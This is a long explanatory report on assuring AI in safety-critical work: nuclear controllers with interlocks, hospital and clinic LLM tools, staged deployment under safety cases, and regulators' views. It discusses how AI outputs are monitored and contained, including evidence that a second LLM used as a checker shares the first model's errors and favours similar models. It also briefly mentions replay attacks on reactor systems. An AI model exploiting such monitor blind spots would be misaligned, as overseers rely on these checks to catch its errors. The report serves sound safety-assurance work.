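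Even two good reviewers miss some errors. If about 6% of errors get past both pharmacists, the hospital can meet its target with a model that makes one serious error in roughly 6,000 lists. But the hospital's test couldn't rule out a rate of about one in 100. At that rate, about 12 seriously wrong lists a year would still get past both pharmacists.

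## Limit what the model can do when review may fail

The hospital can't show by testing that its model is good enough, and its pharmacists miss some of the errors. Engineers often have to use a part they can't prove reliable, so they put something simpler around it and base the safety claim on that. For example, nobody has to prove that a lift's motor controller never fails, because a separate mechanical brake grips the rails if the car moves too fast. A written instruction to the model never to change a dose isn't a reliable limit on its own, because the model may misinterpret or fail to follow it.

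*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives three arguments a plant could make for using AI. A failure might do no harm, other parts might prevent the harm, or the AI might remove more risk than it adds. The first two depend on what engineers build around the AI.

### Simple parts around an unreliable one

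Suppose an AI adjusts a cooling valve in a plant that is safe when the valve is anywhere from 40% to 60% open. A few lines of conventional software, or a metal stop, can keep the valve in that range regardless of the AI's output. Engineers then have to prove that the range is safe and that the limit works, but they don't have to prove how often the AI is wrong.

That proof has to cover combinations and sequences of outputs. Setting two such valves to 40% at once might starve a pump, even though either setting alone would be fine. A controller that swings a valve between its limits every second could wear it out, and Adelard warns that AI outputs can oscillate because they may be very sensitive to noise in the inputs. The limit therefore needs a maximum speed as well as a range. Adelard also notes that a random number generator would be equally safe inside such limits, so the plant still needs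 evidence that the AI is useful.

A limit can also change with the state of the plant. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a controller that learns from scores for its actions (reinforcement learning) sets power targets for a planned type of salt-cooled reactor. A conventional algorithm, the reference governor, checks the targets before they reach the plant. This gives the controller more freedom than a fixed range would, but the checks are only as reliable as the governor's model of the plant.

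Read-only access is a stricter limit. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, distinguish a "digital shadow", which receives data from a plant, from a digital twin, which can also send something back. A model that can only receive data can't open a valve, even if it writes a command to do so. Hardware that passes data in only one direction gives better assurance than a software permission, which somebody could change by mistake. But people can still act on what the model writes. With read-only access, the model at the hospital couldn't change a prescription, but a nurse could still copy a wrong dose from its draft.

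The hospital can catch some of those errors with deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input and follow rules that an engineer can inspect. Missing medicines are a good target, since the pharmacists caught only 57% of the omissions the hospital planted. A short program could compare the electronic chart with the model's list and flag any current medicine that appears in only one. It might catch 95% of missing medicines and overlook the rest because of brand names or handwritten notes.

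If 60% of the model's serious errors are missing medicines, as in the earlier example, the program and a pharmacist together would catch about 96% of serious errors, compared with 71% for the pharmacist alone. This assumes she stays as alert as she was without the program. If one list in 100 contained a serious error, the number of wrong lists reaching patients would fall from about 58 a year to about nine. That is a large improvement for such a simple program, but nine a year is still more than 40 times the hospital's target.

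The model's own confidence values are a much weaker check. Adelard calls them approximations at best, and says nobody should treat them as probabilities or use them to calculate reliability.

A protection system monitors the plant rather than the AI's output, and drops a reactor's control rods if the reactor gets too hot. It needs its own sensors, because if it shares a faulty thermometer with the controller, the controller can overheat the reactor without the protection system detecting it.

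Engineers also have to decide what happens after a check blocks the AI. The hospital can wait for a pharmacist to write the list, which delays the patient but seldom does harm. A plant may be able to leave a valve where it is or shut down. Adelard expects that a conventional backup will rarely be available, because people tend to use AI for jobs that conventional software can't do. So a person will probably have to take over, perhaps after months without practice, and the fallback should keep the plant safe long enough for them to work out what is happening.

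### The PUR-1 experiment

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment, announced in July, that combined several of these limits. The reactor was PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana, which is used mainly for education, according to the university's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor*. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) gives its licensed limit as 10 kilowatts of heat, which is about the power of an electric shower.

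The experiment linked the reactor to high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud system in Virginia. Software calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions to Indiana, where the rod moved and changed the reactor's power. The researchers started with an ordinary automatic control loop, then made it more autonomous by adding a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and kept the power steady without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout.

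The experiment shows that a learned controller can adjust a real reactor from another U.S. state while a separate system has final control. It provides no evidence about LLMs, because the model wasn't one. It also provides little evidence about reliability, because Idaho National Laboratory doesn't report how long the system ran, how often it made a bad adjustment, or whether the safety controls ever had to intervene. The laboratory doesn't describe any tests with a broken connection, a late command or a faulty sensor. Holding the power steady is also one of a controller's easier tasks.

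Using only an auxiliary rod limits what the controller can do, but the limit depends on how much power the rod can add and how fast. An engineer would want to know what would happen if the controller pulled the rod all the way out at full speed, and the announcement doesn't include this. If the reactor would stay safe even then, the controller's error rate would matter much less.

PUR-1 also has an unusually easy fallback. Just after shutdown, a reactor's fuel can still give off roughly 6% of its full-power heat. At PUR-1 that is at most about 600 watts, which the surrounding pool can absorb, so dropping the control rods is nearly all that is needed. At a large power plant it is about 180 million watts, and the fuel will melt after the rods drop unless something keeps cooling it. Prometheus, the laboratory's planned AI-driven reactor, would therefore need a safety case for its own size and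 design.

Remote control also makes it harder to keep the protection system separate. PUR-1 is the only US reactor licensed to run on fully digital safety and control systems, so researchers use it to study replay attacks, in which an attacker feeds old, normal readings into the system to hide what is happening. That work doesn't show that the July experiment was vulnerable. But the safety controls need readings that the remote system can't alter, because false data could otherwise make the controller and the protection system respond incorrectly at the same time.

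The digital twin can't replace the protection system either. Theos and colleagues propose that a reactor's twin should be more than 90% accurate and forecast far enough ahead for someone to evaluate a recommendation before acting on it. That may be enough for planning, but a protection system that worked nine times in ten would barely reach the lowest reliability band for safety equipment.

### What the regulators concluded

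The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US NRC recommend the same general approach in their shared principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. They therefore find it hard to trust AI to perform a function with any level of integrity, and suggest that the integrity may have to come from the design of the whole system.

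The regulators' paper includes most of the limits above. The regulators suggest conventional limits on an AI's inputs and outputs, isolation from other systems, and several independent layers of defence. They also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI. If a failure would have serious consequences and people have time to verify the output, the regulators call for robust verification. If there is no time, either the AI has to work or something more robust has to contain the failure.

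They don't oppose AI in general. If a robot can handle hazardous material in a sealed cabinet, for example, the lower radiation dose to workers may easily outweigh a negligible risk of damaging the cabinet. But they warn that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

Taken literally, the statement about failure probability is too strong. Lee and colleagues measured how often their small model missed its target in 2,000 simulated reactor runs. The regulators lack an accepted way to turn such a measurement into a failure probability that also holds in untested conditions. This probability is easier to establish for a narrow tool with a modest target. In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), companies propose using AI to inspect X-ray images of welds, with a target of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence. Finding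 all 29 such defects in a test of 29 would meet this target. An important safety function may have to be hundreds or thousands of times more reliable.

Later publications have not changed the regulators' position. In February 2025, the NRC was still working out what applicants would have to show to prove AI safe enough, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Adelard concluded in March 2026 that an AI component still can't feasibly match the reliability of conventional software. A month later, ONR wrote that the wider system often needs to include protection in case the AI fails. The NRC's page on the subject, updated on 5 November 2026, still presents the 2024 principles and gives no method for calculating an AI's failure probability.

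An international project that all three regulators support reached a similar view. Its participants studied AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They concluded that when safety depends on an AI, it needs independent layers of defence even if it can explain its output. They also recommended developing standards for verifying AI, which suggests that existing ones aren't sufficient.

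The three regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and ONR says its report is not a formal regulatory position. The NRC reviewed its existing rules and found that they are generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. A company can therefore apply to use AI in a plant now, but it has to make the safety argument itself.

The trade publication Operations Engineer gives a practical way to start that argument. If an AI failure could have serious consequences, the user should set its probability to 1. For the valve, this means assuming that the AI always makes the worst move the stop allows. If the plant is safe even then, nobody needs to know how often the AI makes that move.

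### Why the controller's quality still matters

That argument works when the limits make every possible output safe. It doesn't work when an AI can push a plant into danger and safety depends on a protection system catching it, because protection systems sometimes fail too. If a protection system responds to D unsafe situations a year and fails on a share p of them, the expected number of accidents a year is

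D × p.

The table uses a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands, the border between the two highest bands for safety equipment.

| Controller | Unsafe demands a year | Expected accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Poor | 4 | 0.0004 | 2,500 years |
| Poor, with a limiter that stops 95% of its unsafe moves | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |

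A poor controller that creates four unsafe situations a year, instead of one every ten years, makes accidents 40 times as likely, even with the same protection system. One plant with the poor controller would have an accident about every 2,500 years. If all 94 US reactors used it, there would be an accident at one of them about every 27 years, compared with one in more than 1,000 years with the good controller.

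To offset the difference, the protection system would have to fail no more than once in 400,000 demands. Showing that by testing would take about 1.2 million trials without a failure. Improving the controller or adding a limiter is likely to be much easier. The limiter in the table brings the accident rate most of the way back down, if it and the protection system don't fail for the same reasons.

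The real effect of a poor controller could be worse than fortyfold. Engineers estimate p for the emergencies they expect, such as a failed pump. A learned controller might put the plant in a state nobody had considered, where the protection system works less well. An update could also make the controller worse on the same day at every plant that uses it.

An AI can increase the demands on a reactor's safety systems without operating any controls. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a system that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends skipping some jobs. With less maintenance, the turbine may trip, or stop automatically, more often. Each trip can force the reactor to shut down too, which adds a demand on its safety systems. The managers who approved the AI may have thought it could only affect costs.

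A plant should therefore record how often its protection system has to act, as well as whether it works each time. A rise from one demand in ten years to four in one year would be obvious long before an accident. By the same formula, an AI controller that halved the number of demands would also halve the expected number of accidents. That would be a good reason to use it, if the plant can show the reduction in demands.

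### Tasks with no physical interlock

A wrong diagnosis doesn't set off an alarm the way overheating equipment can, and a safety analysis can sit in a file for years before anyone builds something that depends on it. For such tasks, an organisation has to check the model's output before anyone acts on it, and the available checks catch different errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
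|---|---|---|
| Recalculation by conventional software | Wrong arithmetic and physically impossible results | Wrong inputs, or the wrong calculation |
| Comparison with sources | Invented or miscopied facts | Omissions, misread meanings and faulty reasoning |
| A second LLM | Some errors of meaning and reasoning | Errors that both models make |

Recalculation is the strongest of these where the answer follows from numbers. If an LLM's draft gives the peak temperature of a reactor's fuel after a pump fails, engineers can recalculate it with an established program. But they have to take the inputs from the plant's records. If the draft overstates the coolant flow by 20% and the program uses the same figure, both will give a temperature that is too low, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

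Adelard sees a good use for AI where conventional software can judge a solution but can't easily find one. For example, an AI could propose hundreds of designs for a component, and a simulation could reject the bad ones. Adelard argues that this may be justifiable even if most of the proposals fail. That is right, but the AI's quality still matters, for much the same reason that the controller's does. If the simulation passes one in every 1,000 bad designs and half the AI's proposals are good, about one in 1,000 accepted designs will be bad. If only 5% of the proposals are good, about one in 54 accepted designs will be bad.

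Comparing a draft with its sources can check facts that recalculation can't. Software can confirm that a cited report exists, that it contains the quoted sentence and that the figures match, but it can't determine whether 350°C is a safety limit or a normal temperature. For a diagnosis, it can confirm that the draft reports the blood results correctly, but not that the patient has the disease.

A second LLM can read for meaning and costs very little, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Different versions of a program can also fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions on a million inputs. Six never failed, but at least two of the others failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as if their failures had been independent.

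Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and also that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it.

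These figures may overstate the problem a little. If the answer key to a test question is wrong, two good models that give the right answer will be marked as making the same mistake. The tests also used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, which differ a good deal from a patient's chart. But nothing in the results supports treating a second model as an independent reviewer.

Two models that tend to make the same mistakes can miss far more errors than two whose errors are independent. Suppose two models each get 5% of diagnoses wrong, and a doctor reviews every case on which they disagree. If their errors were independent, and each model picked at random from three wrong diagnoses, they would agree on a wrong one in about one case in 1,200. If instead they were both wrong in 2% of cases and chose the same wrong diagnosis in 60% of those, they would agree on a wrong one in about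 one case in 83. That is still better than a single model, which is wrong in one case in 20. A model from another company that works from the original chart, without seeing the first model's answer, would probably help more, but the hospital has to measure by how much.

If none of these checks is good enough, an organisation can still limit what the model's output is allowed to change. In the weld project, the AI would sort X-ray images into those with defects and those it clears. A radiographer would look at the images with defects that need action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. If 100 of 10,000 images showed a serious defect and the AI found 90, the other ten would be among the cleared images. A radiographer who looked at 5% of the cleared images would find an average of 0.5 of those ten.

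The company could instead have a radiographer look at every image and use the AI only to send images back for a second look. This would save no time, but an error by the AI would be much less likely to hide a defect. A hospital could let a model add diagnoses for a doctor to consider, but not remove any. The doctor should still write her own list first.

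## Decide on deployment, and keep checking afterwards

Testing, review and technical limits each leave some risk, and somebody has to decide whether what remains is acceptable. Operators of British nuclear plants have to set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case. A good safety case lets someone who didn't build the system find the weakest step in the argument and refuse permission because of it.

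### How to write and judge a safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to show a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. In *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, a claim is an assertion that somebody can show to be true, evidence is the test results and records behind it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. ONR rewrote the guide in June 2026 to make safety cases practical working documents again, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

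A useful claim has a number and an end date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a company called RobotCorp, which wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The main claim is that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. A critic would find that figure much easier to challenge than a claim that the agent is "safe and effective". The claim also covers any updates during those three months, which is bold because nobody can test those updates yet.

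The case also has to describe the setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI in robots, recommends naming the model version, tasks, tools, operating conditions, acceptable risk and who has authority over what. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) goes further and doesn't let evidence from one deployment count towards another. That is too strict where the inputs and possible errors match, but it is a sensible default because it requires the applicant to demonstrate the match.

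A reader should be most suspicious where the argument multiplies several small probabilities as if the safeguards failed independently. The evidence should also fit the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts user studies as evidence alongside tests of the model. If safety depends on people noticing errors, the case needs a user study, because benchmark scores don't show whether people notice them.

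RobotCorp's case records "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim. ONR likewise expects a plant to identify the weaknesses in its case and explain what it is doing about them. ONR's guide has an appendix on the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, after decades of flying. A team that has used a chatbot happily for a year may begin its safety case with the same assumption.

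Finally, a named person must sign the case and be able to refuse. ONR wants authority over a safety case to rest with competent people in the organisation, typically those directly responsible for safety, and the organisation stays legally responsible. The signatory shouldn't be the manager who promised the savings. An outsider can ask how many proposals the signatory has refused or narrowed. If the answer is none out of 40, the signature is probably weak evidence that the case is sound.

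ONR also expects disclosure wherever AI drafted a case's text or arguments. This shows the signatory which passages to question most closely, but it doesn't settle the dispute over AI-written licence documents.

### A procedure summariser for the control room

Suppose a nuclear plant wants an LLM to summarise procedures for its control-room operators. The first draft of the safety case claims the tool "helps operators follow procedures safely". The signatory sends it back because no test result could contradict that claim and the draft doesn't say when operators would use the tool.

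The second draft lists the intended uses, including summarizing emergency procedures during an emergency, and cites a model's good marks on the reactor operators' exam. The signatory refuses this use. She rejects the evidence because the exam papers that Hwang and colleagues used contain no emergency procedures. A summary also leaves out steps by design, and operators have the least time to open the full text in an emergency.

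The team has better evidence for briefings before planned work. The model summarised 600 procedures without a serious error, such as omitting a warning or reversing two steps. That rules out a serious error rate above about one in 200. The team also argues that most errors in a summary would do no harm, since operators still carry out the work from the official procedure. To test this, it planted errors in 100 summaries and gave the summaries to crews in the training simulator. Crews took a wrong action in three cases, so the true rate of wrong actions after such errors could plausibly be as high as 8%.

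Together, these results mean that up to one summary in 2,500 could lead to a wrong action. The plant holds 2,000 briefings a year, of which 800 are for work on safety equipment. For those 800, the plant will accept at most one wrong action in 100 years, but the evidence only shows that there would be no more than about one every three years. To close that gap by testing the model alone, the team would need about 19,000 summaries in a row without a serious error. The other 1,200 briefings concern equipment whose failure would cost money without endangering the reactor. For those, the evidence shows that there would be no more than about one wrong action every two years, which is within the plant's limit of one a year.

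| Requested use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right procedure | Allowed | The operator opens the official text and checks its title and number |
| Briefings for work on non-safety equipment | Allowed, in stages | The evidence meets the target |
| Briefings for work on safety equipment | Refused for now | The possible error rate is about 30 times too high |
| Follow-up questions about a procedure | Refused | The team tested only summaries |
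| Summaries during an emergency | Refused | There is no relevant test, and little time to check |

The signatory also records a concern that, after a year of good summaries, crews might read the official procedure less carefully and let more than 8% of errors through. The crews in the simulator were new to the tool and knew that someone was watching them. She therefore approves only the first stage of use. RobotCorp similarly argues only for funding more work on the coding agent, not for deploying it.

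### Release the tool in stages

ONR wants an adequate safety case before each new stage of a project begins. It adds that a plant using AI may need extra protection during early operation, until the risks are better understood. *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation*, an ONR article in Innovation News Network, also encourages trials and pilots before a use of AI becomes established practice.

The plant first runs the tool alongside the old process for three months. The model summarises the procedure for every eligible briefing, about 300 in all, and a reviewer compares each summary with the official text. Crews never see the summaries, so the trial doesn't affect their work. The plant runs this trial because real work may include cases the test set lacked, such as a procedure revised that morning.

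One crew out of five then uses the tool for six months, while a second operator checks each summary before the briefing. With this check, the tool probably saves no time yet. At the end, the crew returns to the simulator for another 100 planted errors. If more than ten lead to a wrong action, the trial ends, because the plant can no longer rule out more than one wrong action a year.

| Stage | Who sees the summaries | Condition for advancing | Condition for stopping |
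|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside the old process, 3 months | Reviewers only | No serious errors in 300 summaries | One serious error |
| Limited use, 6 months | One crew | At most 10 wrong actions from 100 planted errors, and no serious error reaches a briefing | More than 10 wrong actions, or a serious error in a briefing |
| Wider use | All crews | Renewed approval after a year | Two serious errors in a block of 200 summaries |

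At any stage, the plant also suspends the tool if investigators trace a wrong action on real equipment to a summary. The plant resumes use only after the signatory has read the investigators' findings.

In the last stage, a reviewer audits every summary for the first year, which takes 200 hours at ten minutes each. If the true error rate is one in 1,000, each block of 200 summaries has about a 2% chance of triggering a stop, so the plant has roughly a one in ten chance of needlessly halting its use of the model during the year. If the rate has risen to one in 50, a block has a 91% chance of triggering a stop. A stricter rule would catch a bad model sooner but also stop a good one more often.

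The plant should write these numbers down before the first stage, because once people depend on the tool, they will find reasons why a particular error shouldn't count. Crews also need a way to work without the tool, or stopping its use will be too disruptive for anyone to order. They could stay in practice by preparing every fifth briefing themselves. ONR expects safety cases for AI to consider how reliance on it could affect staff skills in the long term.

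### What should trigger a new approval

An approval covers one model version, one group of users and one task. A new version makes the 600 test summaries out of date, and perhaps the simulator results too, since crews may check summaries less carefully if they are more persuasive. ONR warns that changes to a system can invalidate earlier assurance, and that contracts with suppliers have to support secure and traceable updates. A plant can't keep its safety case valid if its supplier can replace the model overnight, so it should insist on a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

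New users may catch more or fewer of the model's errors, though its error rate stays much the same. If the plant gives the tool to trainees, it has to repeat the simulator test with them. A new task, such as summarising maintenance records, needs new evidence on both the error rate and how many errors users catch. The safety case should list in advance the changes that need a full reassessment and those that need only a smaller test, including changes to the prompt, the documents or the screen. It should also have an expiry date, because many small changes can add up without any of them triggering a review.

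Nobody asks for approval when use widens gradually. An operator who finds the briefings helpful may try a summary during a minor alarm, and then tell a colleague that it worked. The simplest defence is to make the software accept only procedure numbers from an approved list. The plant can also use the logs of how people check the tool to see what they use it for. It expects about 100 summaries a month, so 180 would mean that about 80 came from unplanned work. Requests within minutes of an alarm are another warning sign.

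Someone should also read a random sample of requests each month and check whether each one was for an approved use. If all 50 requests in a sample were, the share of unapproved requests is probably below 6%. The logs don't cover chatbots on people's own phones, so supervisors have to ask about those, and staff will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment. A common unapproved use may meet a real need, in which case the plant should test it properly.

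### Waymo: good on city streets, barred from freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis show how permission to deploy an AI system can depend on the setting. The company uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its driving system is ready for public roads, then uses crash data to check that decision. The system does one job, using the car's sensors, so its record doesn't show how reliable a language model would be in a control room.

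Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of about 840 crashes. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that a federal order requires, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by an insurers' institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes in four cities, though a higher rate than human drivers in one of them, Austin. That study covered fewer miles, from 2021 to 2024, and a different kind of crash.

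Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued city service (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

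Both decisions are reasonable. No one was hurt in the construction zone, but a car among road workers can easily kill someone, and a regulator that looked only at injury crashes would have had to wait for one before acting. Stopping the city service as well would have put passengers back into cars with human drivers, who crash more often.

The ban also followed a failed correction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that after similar incidents in the spring, Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. When the problem came back, California required evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In the meantime, Waymo has in effect gone back a stage on freeways, where it is testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

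### What refusing costs

Refusing a tool leaves the old process in place, along with its errors. Before the signatory decides, the plant should score its supervisors' briefings by the rules it used for the model. Suppose supervisors omit an important warning in one briefing in 50. Over 1,200 briefings a year, that is 24 omissions, compared with at most six for the model. Refusing the tool would then mean at least 18 more briefings a year that omit an important warning. Safety staff are seldom blamed for errors that a rejected tool would have prevented, so those errors are easy to leave out of the decision.

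The comparison has to include what people gain from doing the task themselves. A supervisor learns the procedure by preparing a briefing on it, and she would lose that benefit if the model prepared the briefing for her. The plant could keep the benefit by letting her write the briefing and using the model to point out missing warnings. It should also compare the tool with cheaper alternatives. If a printed checklist prevents most of the omissions, adding the model will help much less.

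The best evidence that an LLM in everyday use reduced errors in serious work probably comes from AI Consult, a tool that checks what clinicians have written at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. It runs in the background, reads their notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of the tool, covers 39,849 visits. Diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. But patients' reports of how they fared did not differ significantly, and several of the researchers were affiliated with Penda.

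Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed this with a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. In the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher.

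Patients whose officer had the tool did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. With so few failures, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem by having physicians at two Nigerian clinics examine and treat the same patients as the health workers, and by using laboratory tests.

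The Kenyan trial also found a lot of under-reliance. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified, and they had rated the advice safe in at least 634 of those cases. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

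These results make a good case for deploying such a tool in clinics like Penda's. It cost about four US cents per patient, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events during the trial to it. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without it she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist. The case is weaker for a tool that writes the first draft, because the clinician then makes no independent judgement for the model to check.

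### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output, stopping it and staying aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

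None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there.

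Some serious uses may fall outside the Act's high-risk class. The class includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but a tool that only prepares briefings might not count as one. A nuclear plant in the EU could then use the summariser without meeting these duties, though nuclear safety law would still apply. Checking the legal class is therefore a poor substitute for tracing the possible consequences of an error.

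In the United States, a long-standing federal rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(i), lets only licensed operators manipulate a reactor's controls, with narrow exceptions. The rule doesn't stop an operator from taking a model's advice, and it is hard to apply to software because it assumes that a person is at the controls. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists such "implied manual actions" as one of eight kinds of possible gap in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's framework. The working group preferred to fill the gaps with guidance and ranked new rules among the less desirable options.

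The NRC's AI page, *Super Intelligence* (2026), lists a workshop and a strategic plan but no AI rule for plants. The agency's AI chief, Caroline Carusone, said in September that it needs to know what an applicant's system does, what evidence there is and how it could fail (FedScoop, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). A good safety case would answer those questions. The NRC is also rewriting much of its reactor licensing framework and aims to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), so a plant should check the current wording of any rule it relies on.

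### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 of these policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. He argues that the requirement then makes a poor system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. It also shifts the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

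For example, suppose a model makes a serious error in one case in 100, and an agency will accept one in 1,000. Without reviewers, the agency would reject the model. But if it assumes reviewers catch 95% of errors, it expects a serious error to get through in only one case in 2,000, so it approves the system. If reviewers actually catch 60%, an error gets through in one case in 250, four times the limit.

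The AI Act also requires providers to manage risks and test their systems, which answers part of the objection. But Article 14, which covers human oversight, sets no minimum rate at which overseers must detect errors, and a company might try to satisfy it with a training course and a stop button. The physicians who followed ChatGPT's wrong advice had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating such output.

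Dropping the duty would often be worse, since a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still prevents more than half the harm. Green more usefully proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption. A hospital or a power plant can't hold a public vote on every tool, but it can provide that evidence by planting errors and recording the measured detection rate in the safety case. If it hasn't measured the rate, the signatory should assume that the reviewers catch nothing and decide whether the system would still be safe enough.
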